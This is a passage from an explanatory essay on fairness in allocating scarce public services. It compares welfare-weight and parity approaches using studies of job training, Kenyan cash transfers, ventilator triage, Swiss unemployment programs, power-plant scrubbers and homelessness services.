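where m_i is what client i gains from a little more coaching and the constant k depends on the budget. It follows that w_i = k / m_i, so the people who gain least from the last hour must have the largest weights. Hu and Chen prove that such weights exist for the decisions of any classifier trained to minimize prediction errors.

With whole places instead of hours, the weights are less precise. An allocation is best if everyone who gets a place has at least as large a weighted gain as everyone who misses out. In the two-group example, moving a place from a group A client with an expected benefit of 0.5 jobs to a group B client with an expected benefit of 0.125 jobs is worthwhile only if a job in group B counts more than four times as much as a job in group A.

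| Allocation of the 60 places | Additional jobs, A / B | Weight on a job in B, relative to A, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit first | 20 / 10 | Anything up to 4 |
| Equal true positive rates | 12 / 12 | Exactly 4 |
| All to group B, highest benefit first | 0 / 15 | 4 or more |
| Highest risk first | 0 / 7.5 | None |

No weight on group B can justify the last allocation, which passes over group B's own high-benefit clients. To justify it, the office would have to give extra weight to high-risk people, as in the calculation with ε = 2.

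The weight of 4 in the equal opportunity row comes entirely from the course's effects. If the course improved so that group B's low-benefit clients gained 0.25 instead of 0.125, an office that kept the true positive rates equal would be valuing a job in group B twice as much as a job in group A, instead of four times as much, even though nobody's need had changed. So an office that thinks a particular weight is right for group B can't rely on equal opportunity to produce it.

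### Cash transfers in Kenya

Haushofer and colleagues measured the conflict between need and benefit in the Kenyan cash program mentioned earlier. The charity GiveDirectly gave money to households with thatched roofs in villages chosen at random from 653 in western Kenya. Each household received $1,871, adjusted for local prices, which was about three quarters of a typical household's yearly spending. Surveyors visited households in villages with and without the program between 9 and 31 months after the transfers were due to begin.

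The researchers then used 16 facts that an aid agency could easily collect, such as household size and livestock, to predict how much each of 4,749 households would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. Each household's predictions came from a model trained without that household's results. Only 26% of the households in the half with the lowest predicted consumption per person were also in the half with the largest predicted gains.

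| | Poorest half | Half with the largest predicted gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without the transfer | $503 | $911 |
| Gain in yearly household consumption | $247 | $405 |
| Average household size | 3 | 6 |
| Respondents who were widowed | 36% | 12% |

Household size was the best predictor of both need and gain. Larger households were better off per person and gained more from the same sum, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

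The study used another concave function, g(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α, to decide whom a planner should choose. Under this function, a dollar to someone who consumes y has a weight of e^(−αy), so a larger α means stronger concern for the poor. Lab experiments on risk-taking in Nairobi suggest an α of about 0.001 for people's own choices. The second column below applies the formula to the two consumption averages in the previous table. The other columns describe the half of households that the planner would choose.

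| α | Weight of a dollar at $503, relative to $911 | Chosen households that are in the poorest half | Chosen households that are in the largest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 450 | 96% | 29% |

A planner would choose almost entirely from the poorest half only if they counted a dollar to the poorer group about twenty times as much as a dollar to the other group. This is what Haushofer and colleagues mean when they say that targeting on poverty alone makes sense only for an extremely redistributive planner. Their 2022 working paper made the stronger claim that such targeting is generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner. The published figures don't support that claim, because at the highest values of α the planner chooses hardly anyone outside the poorest half.

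The result also gives little support to targeting on gains alone. The half with the largest gains gained 1.64 times as much as the poorest half, so a planner choosing between the two should pick the poorest half if a dollar there counts more than 1.64 times as much as a dollar in the other half. Based on group averages, α reaches that threshold at about 0.0012, just above the Nairobi estimate.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers' preferred 95% interval for the difference in consumption gains included zero, and the differences in assets and income were smaller. On an index of food security, the poorest half gained about as much as the other half, though the index is closer to a per-person measure and so understates gains in large households. The researchers also warn that choosing the households that gain most could deepen existing inequalities, because widows and households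 with few working-age adults gained less from the money. Those households may need longer or different help.

### Building the weights into a learned rule

The Kenyan study estimated needs and gains first and applied the social welfare function afterward. An office can also build the function into the search for a rule. Usually, a computer compares a set of simple rules, such as "train people under a certain age with earnings below a certain amount", and picks the one with the highest average outcome in trial data.

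In *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2021), Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov replace the plain average with a weighted one. They rank everyone by the outcome they would have under the rule and give more weight to people lower in the ranking. In the best-known case, a person at rank r, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top, has a weight of 2(1 − r), which falls from 2 at the bottom to 1 in the middle and 0 at the top. The weighted average equals the plain average multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality. The ranking depends on who gets the program, so the weights have to be recalculated for each rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, as the trial grows, the chosen rule's performance approaches that of the best available rule at the same rate as when the goal is a plain average. They illustrate the method with a large American trial of job training.

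Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, adapt the idea to programs that people choose to join for reasons missing from the data. One of their criteria is the average outcome among the worst-off share β of the population, which is the ordinary average when β is 100%. In the two-group example, with each client's chance of a job as the outcome, an office that maximizes this average for the worst-off 40% of clients gives all 60 places to group B's low-benefit clients. If β is 70%, the office ranks clients by benefit, because everyone who could gain is then among the worst-off 70%.

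Burgh and Melo's criterion depends only on how outcomes are distributed, not on who the worst-off people are, so it gives no weight to race or sex as such. On American data about college attendance, it moved places toward people with worse prospects, but on data from the job-training trial, it left the assignment unchanged. They also show that the more a planner cares about the worst outcomes, the more data it takes to learn a good rule, because fewer people in the sample provide relevant information.

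In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2024), Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic first find all the rules under which no group could do better without another doing worse. Each of these rules is best for some weighting of the groups, so the planner doesn't have to choose weights in advance. They then choose the fairest of these rules by the planner's preferred measure. In the two-group example, their method would discard ranking by risk, because it isn't the best use of the places even for group B. If the planner's measure were the gap in true positive rates, the method would then choose the allocation with 12 jobs in each group. Hu and Chen show that a parity goal can leave every group worse off, and comparing only these rules on fairness prevents that.

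*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), by Hoda Heidari and colleagues, makes welfare a constraint on the learner. The computer looks for the most accurate predictions, subject to the requirement that

b_1^a + b_2^a + … + b_n^a ≥ τ, with a between 0 and 1,

where b_i is the benefit to person i and τ is a minimum that the designer sets. The left side ranks outcomes in the same way as Atkinson's formula with ε = 1 − a. The justification is that people who didn't know which person they would turn out to be would want to be insured against a very bad result. Hu and Chen note that this ties fairness closely to people's attitudes to risk. For a training program there is a further problem, because b_i depends on the person's label and the prediction, and not on what the program would change. The method suits a lender better than an employment office.

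A poor estimate of benefit can lead an office to choose the wrong people, whichever welfare function it uses. When Haushofer and colleagues replaced their machine-learning method with ordinary regression, the households it chose for a moderately redistributive planner had a predicted gain of $816 but an actual gain of $354. These households had appeared to be both very poor and very responsive, but most of that response was noise.

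### Triage and scarcity

Hospitals usually treat the sickest patients first. In a disaster, many switch to saving as many lives as possible. Under New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, for example, ventilators go to the patients most likely to be saved by them. The appropriate weight for each patient's benefit therefore seems to depend on how severe the emergency is.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, show that a policy can contradict itself when its priority for the worst-off depends on the level of welfare. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator. It would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 20% to 30%, or a stronger patient's from 60% to 90%. The hospital's policy is to maximize average survival in a crisis and to help the worst-off patient otherwise. A crisis means that welfare is below 40%, where welfare is the average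 chance of survival if the hospital has declared a crisis and the worst-off patient's chance if it hasn't. If the hospital declares a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 55%, so there was no crisis. If it doesn't, the frail patient gets the ventilator and the worst-off patient's chance is 30%, which is a crisis.

Their solution is to require the welfare level that sets the weights to equal the welfare level that results from them. In the simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average survival chance and the lowest one, and the lowest counts for more as v rises:

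v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest, which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

The next table applies this to 100 patients, 40 frail and 60 stronger, with the same survival chances as above.

| | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Welfare v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ventilators, stronger patients first | 59 | 20% | 0.424 |
| 50 ventilators, frail patients first | 51 | 30% | 0.421 |
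| 70 ventilators, stronger patients first | 63 | 20% | 0.441 |
| 70 ventilators, frail patients first | 57 | 30% | 0.449 |

The hospital should treat the frail patients first if it has 70 ventilators, but the stronger ones first if it has 50, even though 50 is enough for all the frail. With fewer than 40, some frail patients go without whichever group goes first, so the lowest chance stays at 20% and only the average matters. An employment office with 60 places for its 80 worst-off clients can't raise the lowest chance either, because some of those clients will go without.

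The tipping point depends on how quickly the weight shifts, which the planner still has to choose. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite case, in which the worst off get more priority as conditions worsen. Their example is governments that responded to crises by moving education money toward vulnerable students. An employment office in a recession could reasonably defend either approach.

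### Can anyone agree on the weights?

Critics of the welfare approach often say that people will never agree on whose gains count for more, so an agency should use a neutral rule, such as counting jobs or equalizing error rates. The usual reply is that these rules also imply weights, even if the agency never discusses them. Counting jobs gives everyone the same weight, and in the two-group example, equal opportunity is consistent only with a weight of 4 on group B.

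This reply refutes the claim of neutrality, but it doesn't show that the welfare approach is right. Hu and Chen's proof allows a different weight for each person, so a planner could find weights to justify almost any allocation to people who would gain from it, including one made by lottery or in exchange for bribes. Implied weights are informative only when they are tied to something people can argue about, such as income or baseline risk. They also depend on how the analyst measures gains, so counting wages instead of jobs could change the four-to-one ratio. Some objections don't concern weights. A person might think that deciding by race is wrong whatever the results, or that the office should keep a promise to serve applicants in order.

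The reply doesn't identify the correct weights either. Hu and Chen accept that there may be no single fairest set. They point to economists who have inferred weights from existing taxes and social programs, derived them from theories of justice, or estimated them from surveys and experiments. Each source has a weakness. For instance, weights inferred from existing policy carry over any unfairness in that policy. The Kenyan study's use of risk-taking experiments relies on the assumption that people's caution about their own money reflects how they would want a society to treat its poorest members.

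Officials often don't need to agree on an exact weight, though. In the two-group example, an official who counts all jobs equally and one who counts a job in group B three times as much would fill the 60 places in the same way. Their choices would differ only if one of them used a weight above four. An office can calculate that threshold before it asks anyone for weights, and then ask the public whether one job in group B is worth more than four in group A. In the Kenyan program, by contrast, moving α from 0 to 0.001 doubled the share of recipients who came from the poorest half, so even officials with fairly similar views would have chosen different households.

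## What happens to people's outcomes when parity is imposed

A parity requirement changes which people get a positive decision. The change can help a disadvantaged group, as supporters usually expect, but it can also take help away from that group, or narrow a gap only by giving the better-off group less. The result depends largely on what the decision-maker would have done without the requirement.

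### Fewer positive decisions for both groups

Hu and Chen, who worked out the weights that an allocation implies, also studied what happens to two groups as a designer tightens a parity constraint little by little. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which gives person i the score

s_i = θ · x_i + b

and makes a positive decision if the score is above zero. Here x_i is the person's features, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses θ and b to keep down a penalty for scores that fall on the wrong side of zero or too close to it.

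Error-rate constraints make this training problem hard to solve, so researchers often use a substitute. Hu and Chen used one that requires

| average of (z_i − z̄) × s_i | ≤ ε,

where z_i is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z_i. The left side equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the gap between the two groups' average scores, so a smaller ε forces the averages closer together. But adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves that gap unchanged. The constraint therefore puts no limit on b, and b largely determines how many people score above zero. In this invented example, each group has four people.

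| | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Gap between averages | Positive decisions, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser constraint | 3, 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, −3 | 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Stricter constraint | 2, 1, −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 / 0 |

The gap between the averages has halved, and each group has lost a positive decision.

Hu and Chen show how tightening a fairness constraint on a classifier can leave one group worse off without helping the other. As ε falls, the constraint tightens and the scores shift gradually, but a decision changes only when someone's score crosses zero. Between crossings, a stricter constraint raises the training penalty without changing any decisions. At a crossing, one person gains or loses a positive decision. If the person loses it, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the penalty is higher. One outcome Pareto-dominates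 another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Hu and Chen prove that a designer who always prefers the stricter constraint will sometimes choose an outcome that is Pareto-dominated by the one under a looser constraint. The same reasoning applies to several other substitute constraints that researchers have proposed.

One test used the Adult data, a standard set of US census records for predicting who has a high income, with men and women as the two groups. The constraint made no difference once ε was above about 0.175. Below that, each sex's share of positive predictions moved up and down irregularly as the constraint tightened. At some settings a stricter constraint left men, women and the designer all worse off than a looser one.

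The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in practice or how much people lose. It also measures a group's welfare by its share of positive decisions, so it counts a loan that ends in default as a gain, although Liu and colleagues' work on delayed impact shows that such loans can harm borrowers. In the Adult data, a positive prediction has no benefit for anyone. Most importantly for an employment office, Hu and Chen's setup doesn't fix the number of positive decisions. If an office has 60 places and fills them all, one group can get fewer only if the other gets more. The office then has to ask who gets a place because of the requirement, and how the place affects them.

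### A simulation with Swiss job seekers

Zezulka and Genin traced these effects through to unemployment, using administrative records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. After they limited the data to German-speaking cantons and dropped people who found work before a program could have started, 64,296 people remained. They set aside half, 32,148, for the simulation.

Long-term unemployment here means a full year without a job, counted from the start of a program or, for people who weren't in one, from an estimated start date. The rate was 43.6% among women and 39.7% among men, a gender gap of 3.9 points. Caseworkers could offer six kinds of program, but about three quarters of people got none. On average, vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk by about 11 points, but together they had only 869 places in the simulated half of the data. Language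 courses cut the risk by about 5 points, while job-search programs, by far the most common, raised it by about 3.

The simulation has five steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of long-term unemployment under every program and under none.
2. Give each person a risk score, using a model with no parity constraint, one with a constraint for statistical parity between men and women, or one with a constraint for equal opportunity.
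3. Turn the scores into a priority list.
4. Go down the list and give each person a place until the programs are full. In one version people get whichever available program would help them most, and in the other they get an available program at random.
5. Average the estimated chances from step 1 over the programs that people ended up with, to get a predicted rate for each sex.

The table shows the results when people with the highest risk go first and get the best program still open to them. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

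| | Everyone | Women | Men | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments in 2003 | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Existing places, no constraint | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Existing places, statistical parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 |
| Existing places, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
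| Five times the places, statistical parity | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

With five times as many places, the unconstrained scores nearly closed the gender gap, while the equal opportunity constraint left most of it. Women did better than in 2003 under all of these policies, but they gained less with the constraint than without it.

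In Zezulka and Genin's results, the overall long-term unemployment rate is the same with and without a constraint, to within a tenth of a point, although they describe the constraints in their abstract as undermining efforts to lower it. The constraint moved jobs from women to men. At existing capacity, equal opportunity left about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment. With five times the places, it left about 155 more women and 180 fewer men. An official who counts every job equally would see no loss in this, but one who wants to narrow the gender gap, or who gives extra weight to the group with worse prospects, would see a clear loss.

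### Why the constraint cost women places

Women in the data were at higher risk, and the unconstrained scores reflected this, with the share of women scored above a 50% risk 12 percentage points higher than the share of men. Among people who did become long-term unemployed, the share whom the score had flagged was 17 points higher for women. In lending, a similar gap would mean that people in one group who would repay had a worse chance of getting a loan. Equal opportunity likewise treats the Swiss gap as unfair to men, and the complaint has some merit, because a man heading for a year without work was less likely to be given high priority than a woman in the same position.

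The constraint cut the 17-point gap to 4 by making the distribution of women's scores more like that of men's. For example, if a woman's risk was 48% and a man's was 46%, the adjusted scores might rank him ahead of her. Across thousands of people, these swaps gave men and women roughly equal numbers of places in the effective programs. Both sexes then gained by similar amounts, so the existing gap in their outcomes remained. The unconstrained scores gave women more of those places, so women's rate fell faster. The effect grew with capacity because the best programs were so small in 2003 that reranking people moved few of them into those programs.

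The usual measures of model quality would not have revealed this. All three models were about 64% accurate, so a developer who compared them on accuracy and parity would have concluded that imposing parity had no downside.

The constraints for men and women also affected other groups. In 2003, long-term unemployment was 15.8 points higher among foreigners than among Swiss citizens. With five times as many places, the unconstrained scores reduced that gap to 4.6 points, compared with 5.1 under either constraint.

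Zezulka and Genin applied the constraint to a prediction of who would be out of work, not to the allocation of places, so their simulation doesn't show what would have happened under Kallus and Zhou's version of equal opportunity, which compares responders.

Picking the right program for each person mattered more than any of this. Compared with assigning the available programs at random, it lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points at existing capacity and by 3.7 points with five times the places. Under random assignment, the equal opportunity constraint also widened the gap from 3.6 to 4.0 points at existing capacity.

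### Helping the highest risk or the middle

The order of the priority list is a policy choice, and European employment services have approached it differently. In Flanders, Belgium, the service uses risk scores so that caseworkers contact the people at highest risk first. The Austrian service planned to sort job seekers into those with good, middling and poor prospects and concentrate support on the middle group. Supporters of the plan argued that programs are expensive and do little for people who will find work anyway or who have almost no chance of finding it.

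Zezulka and Genin simulated both. In their Austrian version, people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk go first, in order of risk, and everyone else follows in random order.

| Unconstrained scores, best available program | Overall rate | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Existing places, Flemish priority | 38.6% | 3.2 |
| Existing places, Austrian priority | 38.6% | 3.4 |
| Five times the places, Flemish priority | 34.6% | 0.9 |
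| Five times the places, Austrian priority | 34.6% | 1.2 |

These results don't support the efficiency argument for the Austrian policy. Putting people with the worst prospects last didn't reduce long-term unemployment any further, and it left the gender gap slightly wider. The Flemish order did more for married foreigners, who tended to have the worst outcomes, while the Austrian order did slightly more for groups with better prospects. This is partly because a high risk score reflects what usually happened to similar people, most of whom got no program or an ineffective one. Zezulka and Genin found that the scores tended to overestimate the risk people would face with the best program for them.

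In the simulation, equal opportunity widened the gap under the Austrian order from 3.4 to 3.9 points at existing capacity, and from 1.2 to 2.9 points with five times the places. The result is surprising because a parity constraint might seem most useful to women under this order. A high score sends a person to the back, so lowering women's scores should bring some of them forward.

The real Austrian model was cruder in its treatment of women than the simulated one. Its variable for care obligations could lower a woman's predicted chance of work but never a man's. Its designers defended this as reflecting the harsh reality of who does the caring. Under a policy that withholds support from people with poor prospects, a woman could lose help because she had caring duties.

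### What the Swiss result rests on

Zezulka and Genin prove that an analyst can predict a new policy's effect on a group from old data. For women, the predicted rate of long-term unemployment is the sum, over all kinds of person x and programs d, of

P(x | woman) × P_new(d | woman, x) × P_old(long-term unemployed | woman, x, d).

Suppose 30% of women are of a certain kind and the new policy trains half of them. If 30% of such women became long-term unemployed with training and 50% without, this kind adds 0.3 × (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50%), or 12 percentage points, to women's overall rate of long-term unemployment. Only the share trained depends on the new policy, and the analyst works it out from the proposed rules.

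The formula assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. This is more plausible than usual here because the Swiss data include the caseworkers' own assessments of each client. The new policy also can't send people to a program that no one like them attended before.

The most striking result, the fall in the gender gap to 0.9 points, comes from the scenario with five times the places. The assumption that a program's effect stays the same however many people attend is harder to accept in this scenario, because trained people may compete for the same vacancies. The result also relies on effects that Zezulka and Genin estimated from fewer than a thousand participants in each of the two best programs.

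The gaps are reported without margins of error. The rise from 3.9 points in 2003 to 4.1 under equal opportunity is small enough to be noise. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 is much larger, and the constraints widened the gap under both priority orders and both ways of assigning programs. The gains from matching people to programs are probably somewhat overstated, because the same estimates are used to choose a program and to predict how well it works.

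Zezulka and Genin suspect that risk scores are unnecessary, since an office that has estimated each program's effect could look directly for the best allocation.

### Parity at almost no cost

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same Swiss records to search directly for the best allocation. They built policy trees, short flowcharts that send each person to a program after two or three questions. They aimed to make the choice of program independent of sex and nationality, a form of statistical parity.

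Bearth and colleagues' trees used only age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. Leaving out sex and nationality wasn't enough, because earnings differ so much between groups that they reveal a good deal about both. The method therefore replaces each person's value with its rank within their own group. In an invented example, a tree that sends the bottom 40% of earners in each group to vocational training might set the cutoff at 25,000 francs for foreign women and 50,000 for Swiss men, so that equal shares of both would go. The method then converts the ranks back into amounts of money so that a caseworker can read the rule.

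They measured success as the average number of months in work over the 31 months after a program began. They measured dependence on sex and nationality with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

| | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
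| Tree with ranks and adjusted benefit estimates | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Everyone takes a computer course | 17.87 | 0 |

Imposing parity left average outcomes practically unchanged. Compared with the tree that left out sex and nationality, the adjusted tree made 4.9% of people worse off and 5.0% better off, mostly by one to two months of work. Both groups were older and had earned less than the people whose outcomes did not change.

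The last row of the table shows why parity did so little harm. The trees sent everyone to either a computer course or vocational training, and a computer course for everybody did almost as well as any tree. Moving people between two nearly equally good options to satisfy parity does little harm. The simulation also had no limit on places, whereas in 2003 only about a quarter of these job seekers got any program. Where places are scarce, a parity requirement determines who gets nothing, and mistakes do more harm. When Bearth and colleagues looked only at later months, after the courses had ended, parity worsened outcomes slightly more.

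It isn't clear that any group gained from the change either. Women were 57% of those who lost and 54% of those who gained, and foreigners were about a third of each. The adjustment made access to the two courses more even but did little to reduce the difference in outcomes between the groups. In the simulation by Zezulka and Genin, the average changed just as little, but the constraint moved a noticeable number of jobs from one sex to the other. The average alone would not show this difference between the two cases.

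### Closing a gap by helping less

Some parity requirements equalize benefit instead of errors or places. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, applied one to power-plant scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of the sulfur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. They combined data on 459 American coal plants with the 2005 death rates of people on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, in 35,036 ZIP codes. They used a model of wind patterns to estimate how much of each plant's pollution reached each ZIP code.

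A scrubber cleans the air for everyone downwind of a plant, rich and poor, so an official who wants to help poor areas more has to choose plants whose smoke reaches them. Kim and colleagues compared the quarter of ZIP codes with the highest poverty, measured by how many Medicare members also qualified for low-income aid, with the other three quarters. For any budget, they look for the policy with the smallest gap in average health benefit between the two groups. They reject a policy if another would help one group more without hurting the other, up to a margin that allows for errors in the estimates.

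Almost every scrubber reduced deaths, and the less poor areas benefited more. The method's policy narrowed this gap compared with a policy that maximized the health benefit, but it produced smaller benefits, chiefly in the less poor areas. The health-maximizing policy gave priority to certain plants in the Southeast and the central states, while the fairer policy did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that making the policy fairer reduces its health benefit.

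Part of the gap closed because people in less poor areas lost protection they could have had. If poor areas gained little or nothing in return, then on Adler's account hardly anyone had a claim in favor of the change. The study's figures for each group are averages over thousands of ZIP codes, and some poor communities probably did gain.

Kim and colleagues also calculated what it would cost to avoid the loss. Scrubbers at all 459 plants would cost about $48.8 billion. If the less poor areas must do at least as well as they would if officials spent 20% of that sum to save the most lives, a fair policy needs a budget of at least 30%, about $4.9 billion more, and leaves a wider gap than it would without this condition. The budget also limited how much fairness was possible. If no plant had a scrubber yet, the method found no policy that met its conditions with 10% of the full cost, but found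 one with 12%. When it had to build on the scrubbers that existed in 2005, it could add none until the budget reached 30%.

### Equal in the estimates, unequal in fact

An office that equalizes benefit has to rely on estimates, which will be partly wrong. Suppose an office has 30 hours of coaching for two clients from different groups. It predicts that each hour will raise the first client's pay by $20 a month and the second client's by $10. To equalize the predicted benefit, it gives the first client 10 hours and the second 20, for a predicted gain of $200 a month each. If each hour actually raises either client's pay by $15 a month, the first client gains $150 and the second $300, though the office's records will still show equal gains.

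Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, studied how large this hidden gap becomes in bigger populations. The simulated office divides a budget among people to maximize total predicted benefit while keeping the average predicted benefit equal in two groups, one of which actually benefits less from the same help. With perfect predictions, the true gap is zero. As predictions get noisier, the gap grows at the expense of the group that benefits less, quickly at first and then more slowly toward a ceiling.

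The average gap was about the same with data on 500 people as with data on 8,000, though it varied less from one simulation to the next. This is probably because the office tends to overestimate the benefit to people with the highest predictions. To match the other group's predicted total, the office has to choose a larger share of the group that benefits less, so more of that group's predicted benefit never occurs. More accurate predictions would reduce the gap.

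Osei then trained a model on census data to predict income and used income as the benefit. Equalizing the predicted benefit left 34% of the true disparity that existed without any constraint in California, and 36% in Texas. No one could detect this remaining disparity from the predictions alone. Income is a poor substitute for what a program does for someone. For a real program, the undetected share could well be larger, because expected benefit is harder to estimate than income.

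### When parity helps

A parity requirement shifts places toward the group that the existing rule serves less well, as judged by the requirement's own measure. This helps a disadvantaged group if it is the one served less well and the measure is sound. In the Swiss simulation, ranking by risk already served women better, so parity moved places away from them.

For the care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the effect of imposing parity depends heavily on which parity measure is used. Black patients were about 12% of the patients but already made up a larger share of those who would get extra help. Statistical parity would therefore have cut their share, although correcting the software's bias would have more than doubled it. Equal opportunity would have raised their share if it had used illness rather than cost as the label.

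A bank that has been underestimating a group's ability to repay is a similar case. Both existing rules pass over people who would do as well as those they choose, and a parity requirement can correct some of the mistake even if no one has identified its source. Finding and fixing the source, as the hospital software's maker largely did, usually works even better.

A limit on the gap can also protect a group that a program harms. Kim and colleagues designed simulations in which nearly all scrubbers helped one group and most of them hurt the other. The policy that maximized total benefit installed more scrubbers as the budget grew, because the gains to the first group outweighed the harm to the second. Their fair policy installed fewer, which reduced both the harm and the total benefit. Real scrubbers rarely hurt anyone, but other interventions, such as job training, sometimes do.

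An office also gives up little by spreading places evenly when its estimates are too rough to show which clients would benefit more. Every group can then see that it got a fair chance, which affects whether a program survives. According to Bearth and colleagues, Austria dropped its pilot algorithm soon after strong public criticism of how it treated women and foreigners. They also note that the Swiss agency in charge of job programs promotes equal opportunity regardless of sex or nationality, so for that agency equal access to courses is partly a goal in itself.

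The results on Swiss job seekers, scrubbers and census incomes all come from calculations on past or simulated data. None of these researchers imposed parity on a running program and followed the people it affected. Zezulka and Genin recommend that agencies assign some places at random when they adopt an algorithm, so they can check its effects later. An office that did this could apply a parity constraint to its priority list for some clients and not others, then count how many men and women in each group had found work a year later.

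## Group fairness criteria built for scarce services

A homelessness agency offers several kinds of help, and a household that does not get the best one often gets another. Error-rate parity fits this situation badly because it only distinguishes people who got a positive decision from people who did not. Some researchers therefore compare groups by how much each one gains instead.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still uses error rates to judge models that select people for homelessness aid in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. About 60% of the people who became homeless in the test data were black, compared with 14% of county residents. The models were therefore meant to reach a larger share of at-risk black people than of at-risk white people, and their true positive rates were 1.34 and 1.14 times as high for black people as for white people. These rates describe whom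 the county would reach, but not how the aid would affect them.

### Matching households to services

American communities offer five main kinds of federally funded help.

| Service | What a household gets |
|---|---|
| Homelessness prevention | Short-term, one-time help for a household about to lose its housing |
| Emergency shelter | A bed for a brief stay |
| Rapid rehousing | Help with rent for up to 24 months, without intensive support |
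| Transitional housing | Shared housing for up to 24 months, with a case manager |
| Permanent supportive housing | Long-term help with rent and a case manager, for households at the highest risk |

Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, asked how much an agency could gain by better matching households to these services. They had records on 13,940 households from 75 agencies in a major metropolitan area, and counted a household as re-entering homelessness if it asked for help again within two years of leaving the system. By this measure, 28.6% re-entered. Nearly half of those households had called the homeless hotline but had not received another service by the end of the two years. Most agencies record only the services they provide, so they miss people who ask for help and don't get it, and a shortage of beds can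 make their results look better than they are.

The researchers trained a model that adds up many small decision trees to predict re-entry from a household's characteristics and the service it received. They then changed the service and predicted again to estimate each household's risk under each service. They left out permanent supportive housing because agencies rarely offered it to newcomers.

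Prevention was the best service for 96% of households eligible for it. Among ineligible households, two thirds did best in transitional housing. Emergency shelter was the worst option for about two thirds of all households. If every household had received its best service, the predicted re-entry rate would have been 25%.

No agency has room for that, so the researchers looked for the best assignment with the places available. They minimized the sum of p_ij, where p_ij is household i's predicted risk with service j. Each household got one service, and no service took more households in a week than it had actually taken that week. They did this for 10,043 households over 166 weeks.

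| | Predicted re-entries | Households with lower / unchanged / higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments | 2,855 | |
| Best assignment | 2,611 | 35% / 44% / 21% |
| Best assignment that adds at most 5 points to any household's risk | 2,644 | 26% / 57% / 17% |

The best assignment cut predicted re-entries by 8.5%. Kube and colleagues report a cut of 5.57% because they compare the prediction with the 2,765 households that actually re-entered. The limit on added risk reduced the benefit only slightly, and even a one-point limit left a modest gain.

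These figures depend on estimates for services that households never received, and those estimates could be wrong if caseworkers acted on information missing from the records. The gain is probably also somewhat overstated, for the same reason as in the Swiss simulation.

The households that gained were more likely to be homeless already and to report a disability, and they called the hotline more often. Those that lost were more likely to be still housed and calling for the first time, and to have children. Kube and colleagues were surprised that the most efficient assignment favored households in greater need. It did so by moving some households from rapid rehousing to transitional housing and others from transitional housing to prevention. To make room, it moved some households from prevention to shelter.

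Calling those last households worse off assumes that the original assignment is the right point of comparison. Providers had offered services on a first-come, first-served basis, so a household might have received prevention because it called in a quiet week. The limit on added risk preserves that chance advantage. An agency could instead compare what a household received with the worst or best service it might have had.

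### Improvement and regret

In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) turned these two comparisons into fairness criteria. Here, a household's utility from a service is its chance of not returning to homelessness if it receives that service. Its improvement is the utility of the service it received minus the utility of its worst service. Its regret is the utility of its best service minus the utility of the one it received. Improvement fairness requires average improvement to be equal across groups, and regret fairness requires average regret to be equal across groups.

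In this invented example, an agency has 100 places in transitional housing for 100 single adults and 100 families. Everyone else goes to a shelter. Single adults have a 40% chance of staying out of homelessness after a shelter and an 80% chance after transitional housing. For families, the chances are 70% and 80%. Each cell gives the figure for single adults first, then for families.

| | Equal places | Equal improvement | Equal regret |
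|---|---|---|---|
| Places in transitional housing | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 |
| Average improvement, in points | 20 / 5 | 8 / 8 | 32 / 2 |
| Average regret, in points | 20 / 5 | 32 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
| Households that stay out of homelessness | 60 / 75 | 48 / 78 | 72 / 72 |

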